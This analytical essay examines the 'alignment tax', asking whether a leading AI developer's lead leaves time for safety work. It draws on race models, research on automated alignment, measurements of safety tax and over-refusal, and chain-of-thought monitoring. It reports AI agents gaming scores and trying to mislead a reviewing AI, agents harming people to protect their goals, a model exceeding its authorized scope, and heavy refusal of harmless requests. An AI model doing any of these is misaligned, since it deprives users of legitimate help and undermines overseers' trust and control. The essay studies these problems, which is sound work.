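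Carlsmith makes a similar argument for saving a limited supply of restraint until AI can do much of the safety research, and Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap puts its main pause late for the same reason. But he points out that the supply may not be fixed. Governments and companies that slow down early may get practice at it, set up the necessary institutions and find it easier next time. He adds that people are right to be skeptical of a developer that races to the edge of danger and promises to slow down at the last moment. The point about practice seems stronger for governments than for a company acting alone, since practice won't recover the months the company's rival has gained.

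Saving all six months for later is also risky because the leader may be wrong about where the peak is. A leader that expects it at C = 100 might reach a much more dangerous stage at C = 60 and continue past it without using any of the six months. Given how unsure Cotton-Barratt is, a leader probably shouldn't plan around a single estimate. It could start with the work most likely to carry over to later systems, such as developing better tests, and keep some months for problems that only appear in more capable ones.

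### Settings that trade safety for capability

Even after the peak, developers may be able to gain an advantage by being less careful. In 2021, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that any advanced AI will have what he called dials, which can be turned to make the system safer but less capable, or the reverse.

He gave four examples. A company can test a system for longer before releasing it, which takes staff and computers away from building the next one. It can require people to understand and approve the AI's plans, which slows the AI down. It can limit the AI's access to money, extra computers and the internet. And it can make the AI more cautious about breaking laws and social customs, which rules out some actions that would have worked very well. A moderate amount of testing also helps the developer by showing how well a system works, so the trade-off begins when the company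 tests more than it would for that reason alone.

It is hard to think of a design in which more testing or supervision would never reduce the risk, though four examples don't prove that every design has such a setting. Byrnes argued that researchers shouldn't reject a safety proposal just because it involves a trade-off. They should reject it if some plans would always be beyond the safe version, however much time and money it had, and it was also too weak to do superhuman safety research. Otherwise they should ask how large the tax is and try to reduce it.

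In Cotton-Barratt's terms, turning one of these dials moves the developer from one contour to another. A leader can choose the safer setting while it has months to spare and switch back within a day when a rival gets close. Byrnes expected some people to choose the dangerous setting because they were ambitious, overoptimistic or desperate to solve some other problem. He thought a low tax, developers' wish to keep control of their AI, and some kind of coordination could together lead everyone to choose the safe one.

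One reader objected that a lower tax isn't always better, because governments need precautions they can enforce, and one with a slightly higher tax may be easier to check. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to inspect the settings, and added this to his essay. But he still thought the size of the tax mattered, since more people will try to avoid an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax, even with equally good enforcement.

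### Where two totals are too simple

Cotton-Barratt points out that capability and safety aren't really single numbers. If developers switch to a new kind of AI, some of their earlier safety investment may no longer be relevant. In the example, losing the original 10 units of safety investment would lengthen the pause from four months to five. He also thinks a system far ahead of its competitors may need more or less safety work than one that is barely ahead, so the size of the lead could change the alignment tax.

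The two totals also affect each other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capability research, because developers can't make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system as a researcher. A rival that skipped the 40 units might then lose some of the time it had saved. One reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly objected to its treating capability and safety separately. Carlsmith accepted that they weren't independent, but still found it natural to think of safety as having to keep up with capability.

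The order of the work also matters. Some safety research can start only when AI reaches a certain level, and people may need time to think about the results or learn to use them. Suppose the 40 missing units consist of two steps of 20 units each, the second step depends on the first, and each takes at least three months. The pause then lasts at least six months instead of four. A six-month lead is only just enough, and doubling the developer's budget wouldn't shorten the pause.

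## The view that a lead cannot buy a method nobody has

A developer with two three-month steps to do in order at least knows what the steps are. Some researchers think nobody knows even that about aligning superhuman AI, which would make "tax" the wrong word. The word suggests that a method already exists and that developers only have to decide whether to accept the disadvantages of using it. If nobody has a method, a leader that pauses for six months gets six months of research, which may or may not find one.

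Having no alignment method is different from facing the maximum tax, where aligning a system removes all of its usefulness. A method could take decades to find and still have a low alignment tax.

Optimists accept part of this argument. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that nobody has worked out how to align superintelligence, though he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. He says current research is "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what their models produce.

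### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued in detail in 2022 that some alignment research can't be hurried. He was answering AI researchers who defended their capabilities work by saying it advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities. Their defense is a version of differential technological development, the idea of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make the world safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

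In Soares's toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he suggests, this part might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for these four pieces. Research that completed all 900 shareable years but brought AGI two years closer would be a disaster, because it would leave 24 years for work that needs 25.

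Soares thinks many people can study the behavior of an existing AI at once. He expects the serial work to be mostly theoretical, where someone has to find the right concepts before anyone else can use them. He compares it to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to go away and rethink the subject for years. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, and replacing those may take a new generation of researchers. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that a field of any size could fit them into five years.

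Bowkis and colleagues give an example that fits this pattern. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether. Michelson and Morley's experiments challenged this in 1887, but Einstein did not publish special relativity until 1905.

A lead looks very short compared with such periods. Six months is 2% of one of Soares's 25-year pieces. At human speed, six months is also too short for the work that researchers can share, because each piece of it takes five years even if the leader hires every alignment researcher in the world.

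The model's weakness is that Soares made up its numbers, as he readily admits. Nothing in it shows that the longest piece takes 25 years rather than two, so a company can't take his 25 years as an estimate. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a broader criticism, that a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares lacks empirical evidence. The missing evidence doesn't show that Soares is wrong, because nobody can yet run experiments on a superintelligence.

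### No method, no price and no receipt

People who doubt that a lead gives a developer enough time for alignment may mean that no method exists yet, that nobody knows how much delay a method would cause, or that the developer couldn't tell whether it had done enough. Each claim affects the test D ≤ L differently.

If no method exists, D includes the time needed to discover one, and an open research problem has no set time by which it will be solved. A longer lead gives researchers a better chance of discovering a method in time, but the leader cannot calculate how much better.

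Not knowing how long the alignment work will take is easier to handle. Suppose a leader has a six-month lead and thinks the work is equally likely to take 3, 12 or 60 months. The average is 25 months, more than four times its lead, but it still has a one-in-three chance of finishing in time. Extending the lead to eleven months wouldn't change that chance. Extending it to twelve would double the chance to two in three, and more time would then make no difference until the lead reached sixty months. The leader also learns how long the work might take as it goes. If it hasn't finished after three months, the work must take at least twelve, so it can't finish within its lead. It might do better to save the remaining three months or use them to persuade its rivals to wait.

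The uncertainty could be wider than that. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, uses a scale of difficulty by Anthropic's Chris Olah. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo program to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine. The essay describes Apollo-level difficulty as very possible and expresses some skepticism that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. Nobody can confidently convert this scale into months.

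The third claim is the most troubling for a leader, because it could pass the test and still fail. Take the same three possible costs, and suppose the leader checks its system after three months. The check always passes an aligned system but also passes a misaligned one 20% of the time. The chance that a system which passes is misaligned is then

(2/3 × 0.2) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.2) ≈ 29%.

The leader has stayed within its lead and has a good test result, but there is more than a one-in-four chance that it is about to deploy a misaligned AI.

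Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this failure, in which errors go undetected, from not finding a solution. A developer that finds no solution knows it has failed and can keep waiting, if its rivals let it, while one with undetected errors goes ahead believing it has succeeded.

Collecting more evidence may not help much. In the example, a second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce the 29% to about 7%, but a check that always made the same mistakes as the first wouldn't reduce it at all. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all conclude the next AI isn't scheming and all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Someone who counted them as ten separate findings would be far too confident, because if the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

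The researchers Transformer asked knew of no public test for whether an AI is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no consensus on what would be good enough.

### How much of the wait AI could remove

The obvious reply to Soares is that he is counting years of human work. AI could do one of the 25-year pieces within a six-month lead if it worked 50 times as fast as people, and a five-year piece if it worked ten times as fast. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues for automation largely because aligning superintelligence may require a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

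The speedup has to apply to nearly everything, though. Let N be the length of a sequence of steps at human speed, h the share that people must still do themselves, and b the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The sequence then takes

N × (h + (1 − h)/b).

If people have to do a tenth of a 25-year piece of work, it will take at least two and a half years, however fast the AI does the rest. To finish in six months, people could do at most 2% of the work, and only if the AI did the rest instantly.

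People would need some of the remaining time to understand and check the results. Carlsmith expects this to be easiest where success means raising a number, fairly easy in normal science, where researchers can test a hypothesis or check a proof, and hardest in conceptual research, where people can only think about whether an argument is right. He hopes AI can do a great deal of experimental work on better ways of checking, which people can then use to automate conceptual research. But the work Soares expects to be slowest is mostly conceptual, so AI's help would be hardest to check where a leader most needed it.

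Leike is less worried about this. Deciding which research is worth doing takes up only a small part of his team's time, and he thinks AI could make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. One reader replied that research requires judgment throughout. An AI writing research code constantly decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and checking every such choice is impractical. Repeating an experiment also won't expose an error that every copy of the same model makes.

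An informal poll at Anthropic around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 gives a rough measure of how much AI was helping in late 2025. Alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which would be a fair exchange if the tools made the remaining staff about 11% to 33% more productive. Models have improved a lot since then, but a fiftyfold speedup is a very different kind of change from gains of that size.

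### Automated researchers and ten known failures

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 AXRP podcast interview, gives the deadline as four years, eight times as long as a six-month lead. The team later collapsed, but AI agents have since done some of this kind of research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

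The August 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which agents reduced ten known alignment failures, are the most useful test so far. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure they had three to five benchmarks, and their score on each was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that did not improve every benchmark scored zero overall. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions, and they didn't allow agents to copy the behavior of a stronger model.

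According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practiced on. Starting an agent from a human researcher's idea didn't improve its results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because their best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

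Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to what a leading developer would need, having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had been through little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72%. Sixty hours is less than 2% of a six-month lead, so if all alignment work were like this, a leading developer would need very little of its lead to do it.

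This result is weaker than the main experiments in one respect, because the final comparison uses Petri, the same tool whose score the agent was trying to improve. Petri simulates difficult situations to bring out bad behavior. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which is a fairer description.

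A well-characterized failure is one that people already know how to measure, so the experiments show that AI can make some alignment work quick and cheap, but they provide much less evidence about problems for which nobody has a test. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to improve if a failure is new, or too rare in present models for anyone to have written a benchmark. The main worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is a failure of this kind. The essay warns that training AI to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company, will favor systems that seek power and hide their aims. Developers had barely begun such training when the essay appeared, so their success with current faults doesn't show how long this one would take to fix.

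Slower experiments could also use up the time that automation saves. Five agents making about 150 attempts go through roughly 30 rounds, which take 15 hours at half an hour of training each. If a failure appeared only after the AI had worked for three days, the same 30 rounds would take 90 days, half of a six-month lead. Extra computers could run more attempts at once, but agents that learn from earlier results would still have to wait for those results.

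A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating attempts, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A leader relying on more capable agents might not know which results to trust.

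### Aligning only the next system

A leader may not need a complete method. Carlsmith recommends aiming for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and the MVP could do much of the remaining work. Using it doesn't require a full handoff, because people can keep checking what it does.

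Leike makes the same argument. He thinks alignment researchers will be able to supervise an AI at this level because it would be working in their own field, and that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, an AI as good as them could too. He may be right about the AI's ability, but his argument doesn't establish how long the AI would need. A human-level AI would still have to do the serial work Soares describes one step at a time.

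*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls the plan very good but gives several reasons not to depend on it. Making the automated researcher trustworthy may itself require solving some of the hard problems. People who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask for or how to judge the answers. In a race, there may not be time to leave everything to the end. Carlsmith also lists lack of time as a way to fail even with a safe and capable AI researcher, and admits he has no clever answer.

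The plan also has to work more than once, since each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. If each decision independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance of ten in a row is about 90%.

### Spending a lead without a full solution

Six months of work may make a disaster less likely even if it can't produce a complete method. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Greenblatt thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Recent models provide some support for this. Leike says that fairly simple changes to training almost eliminated one kind of misbehavior, in which AI agents harm people to protect themselves or their goals, in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

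A pause can be worthwhile even if the leader has neither certainty nor a finished method. Suppose the leader puts the chance of catastrophe from its own system at 40%, and a pause would lower this to 30%. If the risk would be 60% should a rival overtake it, the pause reduces the overall risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below one in three.

This depends on the ten-point reduction being real. Work that removes only the visible signs of misalignment could leave the risk at 40% while making people more confident. The danger may also grow faster than safety work progresses. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

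Safety research can be useful even when it fails to make a system safe. Carlsmith points out that it could produce evidence of danger, which would give people a reason to hold back.

Soares's argument doesn't count against pausing either, because in his model every month before AGI matters. The value of a leader's six-month pause depends on how much of the serial work people have done before it begins. The pause could be enough to finish one of the 25-year pieces if that piece needs only another six months, but it would make almost no difference if researchers are still in the second year.

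## The view that safety costs little or nothing, and the measurements

Companies have ways to make today's models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, even though there may be no known way to align superhuman AI. Some researchers think these methods cost very little, or even make the models better products. If all safety work were like this, a company wouldn't need a lead over its competitors to do it.

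### From extra time to lost test scores

Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning papers, which use "alignment tax" more narrowly than Yudkowsky or Christiano did. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the tax to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. That paper, from Anthropic, describes the tax as the possibility that aligned models are weaker than unaligned ones, which leaves out calendar time and staff costs.

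Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, turn this into a formula. If J₀ is a model's average score on reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ is its score afterward, the safety tax is

max(J₀ − J₁, 0).

The formula gives a tax of 5 points to a model that drops from 60 to 55, but a tax of zero to one that improves from 60 to 65, so it can't show a benefit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but researchers are still trying to settle whether it does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, more sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must reduce the other. Researchers have found both losses and gains since the first experiments.

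### Losses in small models and gains in large ones

Askell and colleagues tested a very mild form of alignment, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They gave it to language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model took the same tests with and without the prompt, so the comparison was fair.

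On two tests of writing Python code, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, but changing the format of the questions made a much bigger difference.

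These scores don't reflect the space and computing power that the prompt used each time. The models could take in only 8,192 tokens (words and word fragments) at once, and the prompt probably filled more than half of that. Askell and colleagues mostly solved this by training the models to behave as if they had already read the prompt. They warned that stronger forms of alignment might still carry an alignment tax.

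OpenAI used a stronger form to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the answers it produced. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as a reward for further training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

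At first, RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, one of choosing sensible endings for passages, and one of translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. This reduced the losses on every test without making the contractors like the answers any less. The model now beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but was still behind on reading comprehension and translation. The researchers also tried penalizing the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point, but this did more damage to its answers and never fully restored its reading scores. The size of the tax thus depended a good deal on how the model was trained.

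On requests from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large, unaligned GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt to help it follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took about 1.6% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5% to 20% for the whole development cost is higher because it includes researchers and contractors.

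Anthropic's work on RLHF produced a similar result. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, in a passage quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some of their abilities, while larger ones gained. They also reported that developers could combine alignment training with training in coding or summarization without harming either. They thought this was unsurprising, since "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability" and larger models are better at learning most things.

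### The case for a negative tax

In September 2024, researchers at AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, used results like these to suggest that the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that whatever makes a system aligned also makes it more capable. LessWrong's reference entry had treated zero as the lowest possible tax.

They think the incentives to build more powerful AI are too strong for most developers to accept a sacrifice for safety. But developers would adopt an alignment method that also made AI more capable, to keep up with their competitors. A company wouldn't need a lead to use such a method, and governments wouldn't need to require it. The ideal method would eliminate existential risk and improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it.

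Their main example is RLHF, which all the leading AI companies use, including some that the researchers think hardly care about alignment. They also point out that GPT-4 is more useful and more aligned than the pretrained model underneath it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports that most of OpenAI's paying customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of a similar size, and thinks they probably still would if the pretrained models used far more computing power for each answer.

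Their other examples are weaker. They claimed that OpenAI's o1 models were the best evidence yet that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves its abilities and its safety, but a commenter replied that OpenAI's public documents didn't confirm it had trained o1 this way. The researchers were most excited about giving AI something like human empathy, so that it would automatically consider how its decisions affect others. Nobody had shown that this would work. They called the whole idea "fairly speculative and optimistic" and warned that companies might present ordinary capability research as safety work.

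They also accepted that a system with a negative tax might still have something like Byrnes's dials, which would let developers trade some safety for a little more performance.

### Helpful products and dangerous systems

The usual objection is that RLHF trains a model to be helpful as well as to avoid harm, and the helpfulness training may account for all the gains. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* doubted that a model would become less capable if its raters rewarded only helpful answers and ignored harmlessness. If that is right, a pretrained model is the wrong baseline for measuring how much capability a model loses when it is trained to avoid harm.

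Let B be the score of the pretrained model, H its score after training only to be helpful, and A its score after training to be both helpful and safe. The total change is

A − B = (H − B) + (A − H).

AE Studio's argument relies on the total change from B to A being positive. But a company that only wanted a good product could stop at H, so the alignment tax is the drop from H to A. That drop can be large even when A is far above B.

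Making a model more helpful can also make it more harmful in some uses. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's text was less toxic than GPT-3's when they asked both models for respectful text, but much more toxic when they asked for toxic text. InstructGPT had become better at doing what people asked, which is most of what customers pay for but doesn't by itself prevent misuse. Leike also notes that the customer preferences he reports don't account for content restrictions, which might make a model less useful.

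Preventing an AI takeover may be a different task again. Another commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment work on a model's usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe transformative AI and the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work could improve every product and still leave the dangerous system much easier to build. The AE Studio researchers agreed that making models more useful doesn't make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They said this was why they wanted methods strong enough to do both, and that they weren't celebrating every capability gain from alignment research.

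A third critic argued that RLHF makes matters worse by hiding a model's failures from people who might otherwise work on them. The researchers thought this was clearly wrong about current models, which might explain to anyone how to make anthrax without RLHF and similar methods. They accepted that RLHF is imperfect and won't work for much more powerful systems. Their reply is a reasonable defense of RLHF's value, but it doesn't show that the tax is negative, because refusing to explain how to make anthrax is part of the step from H to A, and a company wouldn't necessarily need its model to refuse in order to sell a good product.

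### Safety training for reasoning models

Some later experiments measure that step more directly in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning.

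| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The result for SafeChain depends on the baseline. Its score is 7.1 points lower than that of the reasoning model just before safety training. This is the fair comparison, because the company already had the better model and gave up some of its ability for safety. SafeChain's score is also 15.6 points higher than the original model's, which looks like a negative tax. DirectRefusal made the model much safer but lowered its score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training.

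Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using a single difficult science test, GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one model, based on DeepSeek's work, by only one point, but that model still gave harmful answers to 42% of the safety questions, down from 51%. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points with SafeChain and became slightly less safe, so safety training can evidently make a model less capable without making it safer.

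These losses are real, but they are probably larger than a careful developer would face. The training used only harmful questions, with no ordinary problems to help the model retain its other abilities. OpenAI had already found with InstructGPT that mixing in other material reduced this kind of loss. Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable in the pipeline they studied, where safety training comes after reasoning training is finished, but a developer can choose a different pipeline.

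### Training safety and reasoning together

Sun and colleagues trained models on harmful requests and on problems in math, coding and other subjects at the same time. A separate AI graded each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning recognized the danger, whether everything the model wrote was harmless, whether the answer matched the reasoning, and whether the refusal offered useful advice.

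They also changed how the model learns when the two goals conflict. At each step of training, let s be the direction in which the model's parameters should move to become safer, and r the direction that would improve its reasoning. If the two directions conflict, so that s · r is negative, the researchers replace s with

s − (s · r / |r|²) r.

This removes the part of the safety step that would undo progress in reasoning and keeps the rest. It is exact only for very small steps, although Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the damage larger steps can do. It also protects only the kinds of reasoning in the training problems.

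The table shows how the paper's method and three competing methods changed the original model's average score on five tests of math, coding and knowledge.

| Safety method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVeR² | +1.5 points | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.5 | −9.0 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44% to 93% and lowered the average ability score by less than a point. That is far better than either result for s1.1. The remaining differences are too small to show whether the tax is positive or negative. One of the five tests, a math competition, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the average across all five by about 0.7 points.

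Some individual scores also changed more than the average did. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, though gains on other tests offset most of that loss. A company selling a coding assistant would care about that six-point drop even if the average barely changed.

With the rival methods, STAR-1 and Alpha-Align, larger models lost more ability, possibly because stronger models have more to lose. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models lost less, but they used a different method on a different kind of model, so these results don't refute theirs. Still, a company can't assume that the alignment tax will disappear as its models grow.

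The comparison also favors SAVeR² because the safer model had extra practice at reasoning and the original didn't. A fairer baseline would be the same model after the reasoning practice but without the safety training. Sun and colleagues do define the tax at each step against an update for reasoning alone when they derive their method, but their main results include no model trained that way. The gain from extra practice may therefore be hiding a loss from safety training. When they left out the reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell further, to 30.1%.

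They also used the method on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. On a test of reasoning safety, the share of responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. This is useful evidence that a large model can become safer with little loss of performance, although MMLU is a weak test of how well it solves long problems. The training used 1,024 chips, so the development cost was not trivial.

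Another recent experiment found small changes. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports the effects of extra safety training on four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Their scores on four tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning changed by between −3.7 and +3.0 points. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods, they improved by 9 to 14 points. Counting that as a gain in general ability would be misleading, because alignment is meant to improve truthfulness. At least three of the models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the results measure the effect of adding more safety training, not of aligning a model from the beginning.

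Comparing finished models from different companies is less informative. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on which organization made them. Within an organization, the correlation between capability and safety was close to zero on average. This is some evidence against a large, fixed trade-off, which would usually make a company's safer models weaker. But a company might put more effort into the safety of its best models, which would hide any loss of capability, because nobody can observe how capable those models would have been without that effort.

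### Unnecessary refusals

A model can keep all its skill at math and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) notes that ordinary tests rarely set off a model's safety mechanisms. They can detect forgetting caused by safety training, but they miss most of the usefulness lost to excessive caution. The paper instead recommends testing with harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer.

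Sun and colleagues tested the model on three sets of such questions. On average, it wrongly refused 4.7% of them before SAVeR² training and 47.7% after. When they added harmless examples to the training, the rate fell to 22.3%, still almost five times the original, and the model also became slightly less safe.

The version that refused 47.7% has the same reported safety scores as the 7-billion-parameter model in the main results, so they appear to be the same model. If so, the model that lost less than a point on the ability tests also refused almost half of the harmless questions that looked dangerous. It kept nearly all of its ability by the safety tax formula, but it might have been useless to a nurse asking about fatal drug doses.

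For most customers the loss would be much smaller, because the researchers chose these questions for being easy to misjudge. If 1% of a company's requests were like this, raising the refusal rate on them from 4.7% to 22.3% would mean refusing about 0.18% more of all its requests. If half were, as might be true for a company that tests computer security, it would mean refusing almost 9% more.

### The cost of readable reasoning

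Safety can also affect which model a company chooses to run. A reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, can help people or other AI systems notice when it is planning to cheat or deceive them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a company gives up to keep those steps informative.

OpenAI trained a family of models, using up to about a hundred times as much computing power for the initial training of some as for others, and then trained them all further on the same math, science and coding problems. It compared how capable the models were with how well a monitor could predict their behavior from what they wrote. A small model that reasoned for longer could often do about as well as a large one that reasoned briefly, and its behavior was easier to monitor.

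The company needs extra computing power for this, because the small model has to write more. Using the same power to let the large model think longer would make it slightly more capable but much harder to monitor. OpenAI describes the loss in capability as small but doesn't give a figure in its announcement, so the loss can't be compared with a developer's lead.

The comparison is fairly good because the models had the same later training and OpenAI compared them at equal levels of capability. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the overall pattern. It tested their abilities on problems similar to those they had trained on, so the trade-off might be different on unfamiliar work. It also didn't count the extra time a user waits for the smaller model to finish, which in an urgent task could matter more than the computing cost.

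A company may not have to pay this cost on every request, because an overseer could ask the model follow-up questions only when something looked suspicious. In results it called preliminary, OpenAI found that asking a model about its answer, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", often made its behavior easier to monitor. The model's new reasoning revealed more than its direct reply. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used didn't seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor, but it couldn't rule out that much more training would.

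### Delay and the shelved model

Very few of these experiments measure delay. Huang and colleagues' safety training took about 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 minutes for SafeChain on eight chips, which is negligible compared with a six-month lead. But those times cover only the final training run and exclude building the dataset, trying methods that fail, and testing whether the finished model is safe enough to release.

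Alignment training improved InstructGPT's performance for most uses, but the work still took Leike's team about nine months, which is longer than many developers' leads over their competitors.

Weak alignment can also delay a model's release. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, after internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If OpenAI had already had a reliable way to keep the model within that scope, it might have released the model on time.

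This supports part of the AE Studio argument. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts needs it to stay within its permissions, so better alignment would also make a better product. But this doesn't show that there is no alignment tax, because OpenAI still has to find a method that works, and a less careful company might have released the same model anyway.

The alignment tax is only the part of such a delay that a careless developer would have avoided. Suppose fixing a model takes three months, and any developer would have to spend two of those months making it sellable. The tax is then one month. If a careless developer would have released the model immediately, the tax is all three months. Outsiders can't easily tell which case is closer to what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

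A leading developer building models much like today's could therefore reasonably expect to lose little performance to safety if it trains for safety and ability together and watches for unnecessary refusals. It has much less basis for estimating how many months the work will take, and these experiments don't show how much performance or time it would lose by using an untested method on a far more capable system.

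## How rivals' choices change what a leader can afford

Even if a developer knows exactly how long its safety work will take, it could misjudge whether it has time for it, because its rivals may change their plans in response. The test D ≤ L assumes that they don't. Rivals may cut their own testing if they see a chance to get ahead, or take more care if the leader is out of reach. Several researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to work out when each happens.

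### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) describes a model that many later writers have extended or disputed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win.

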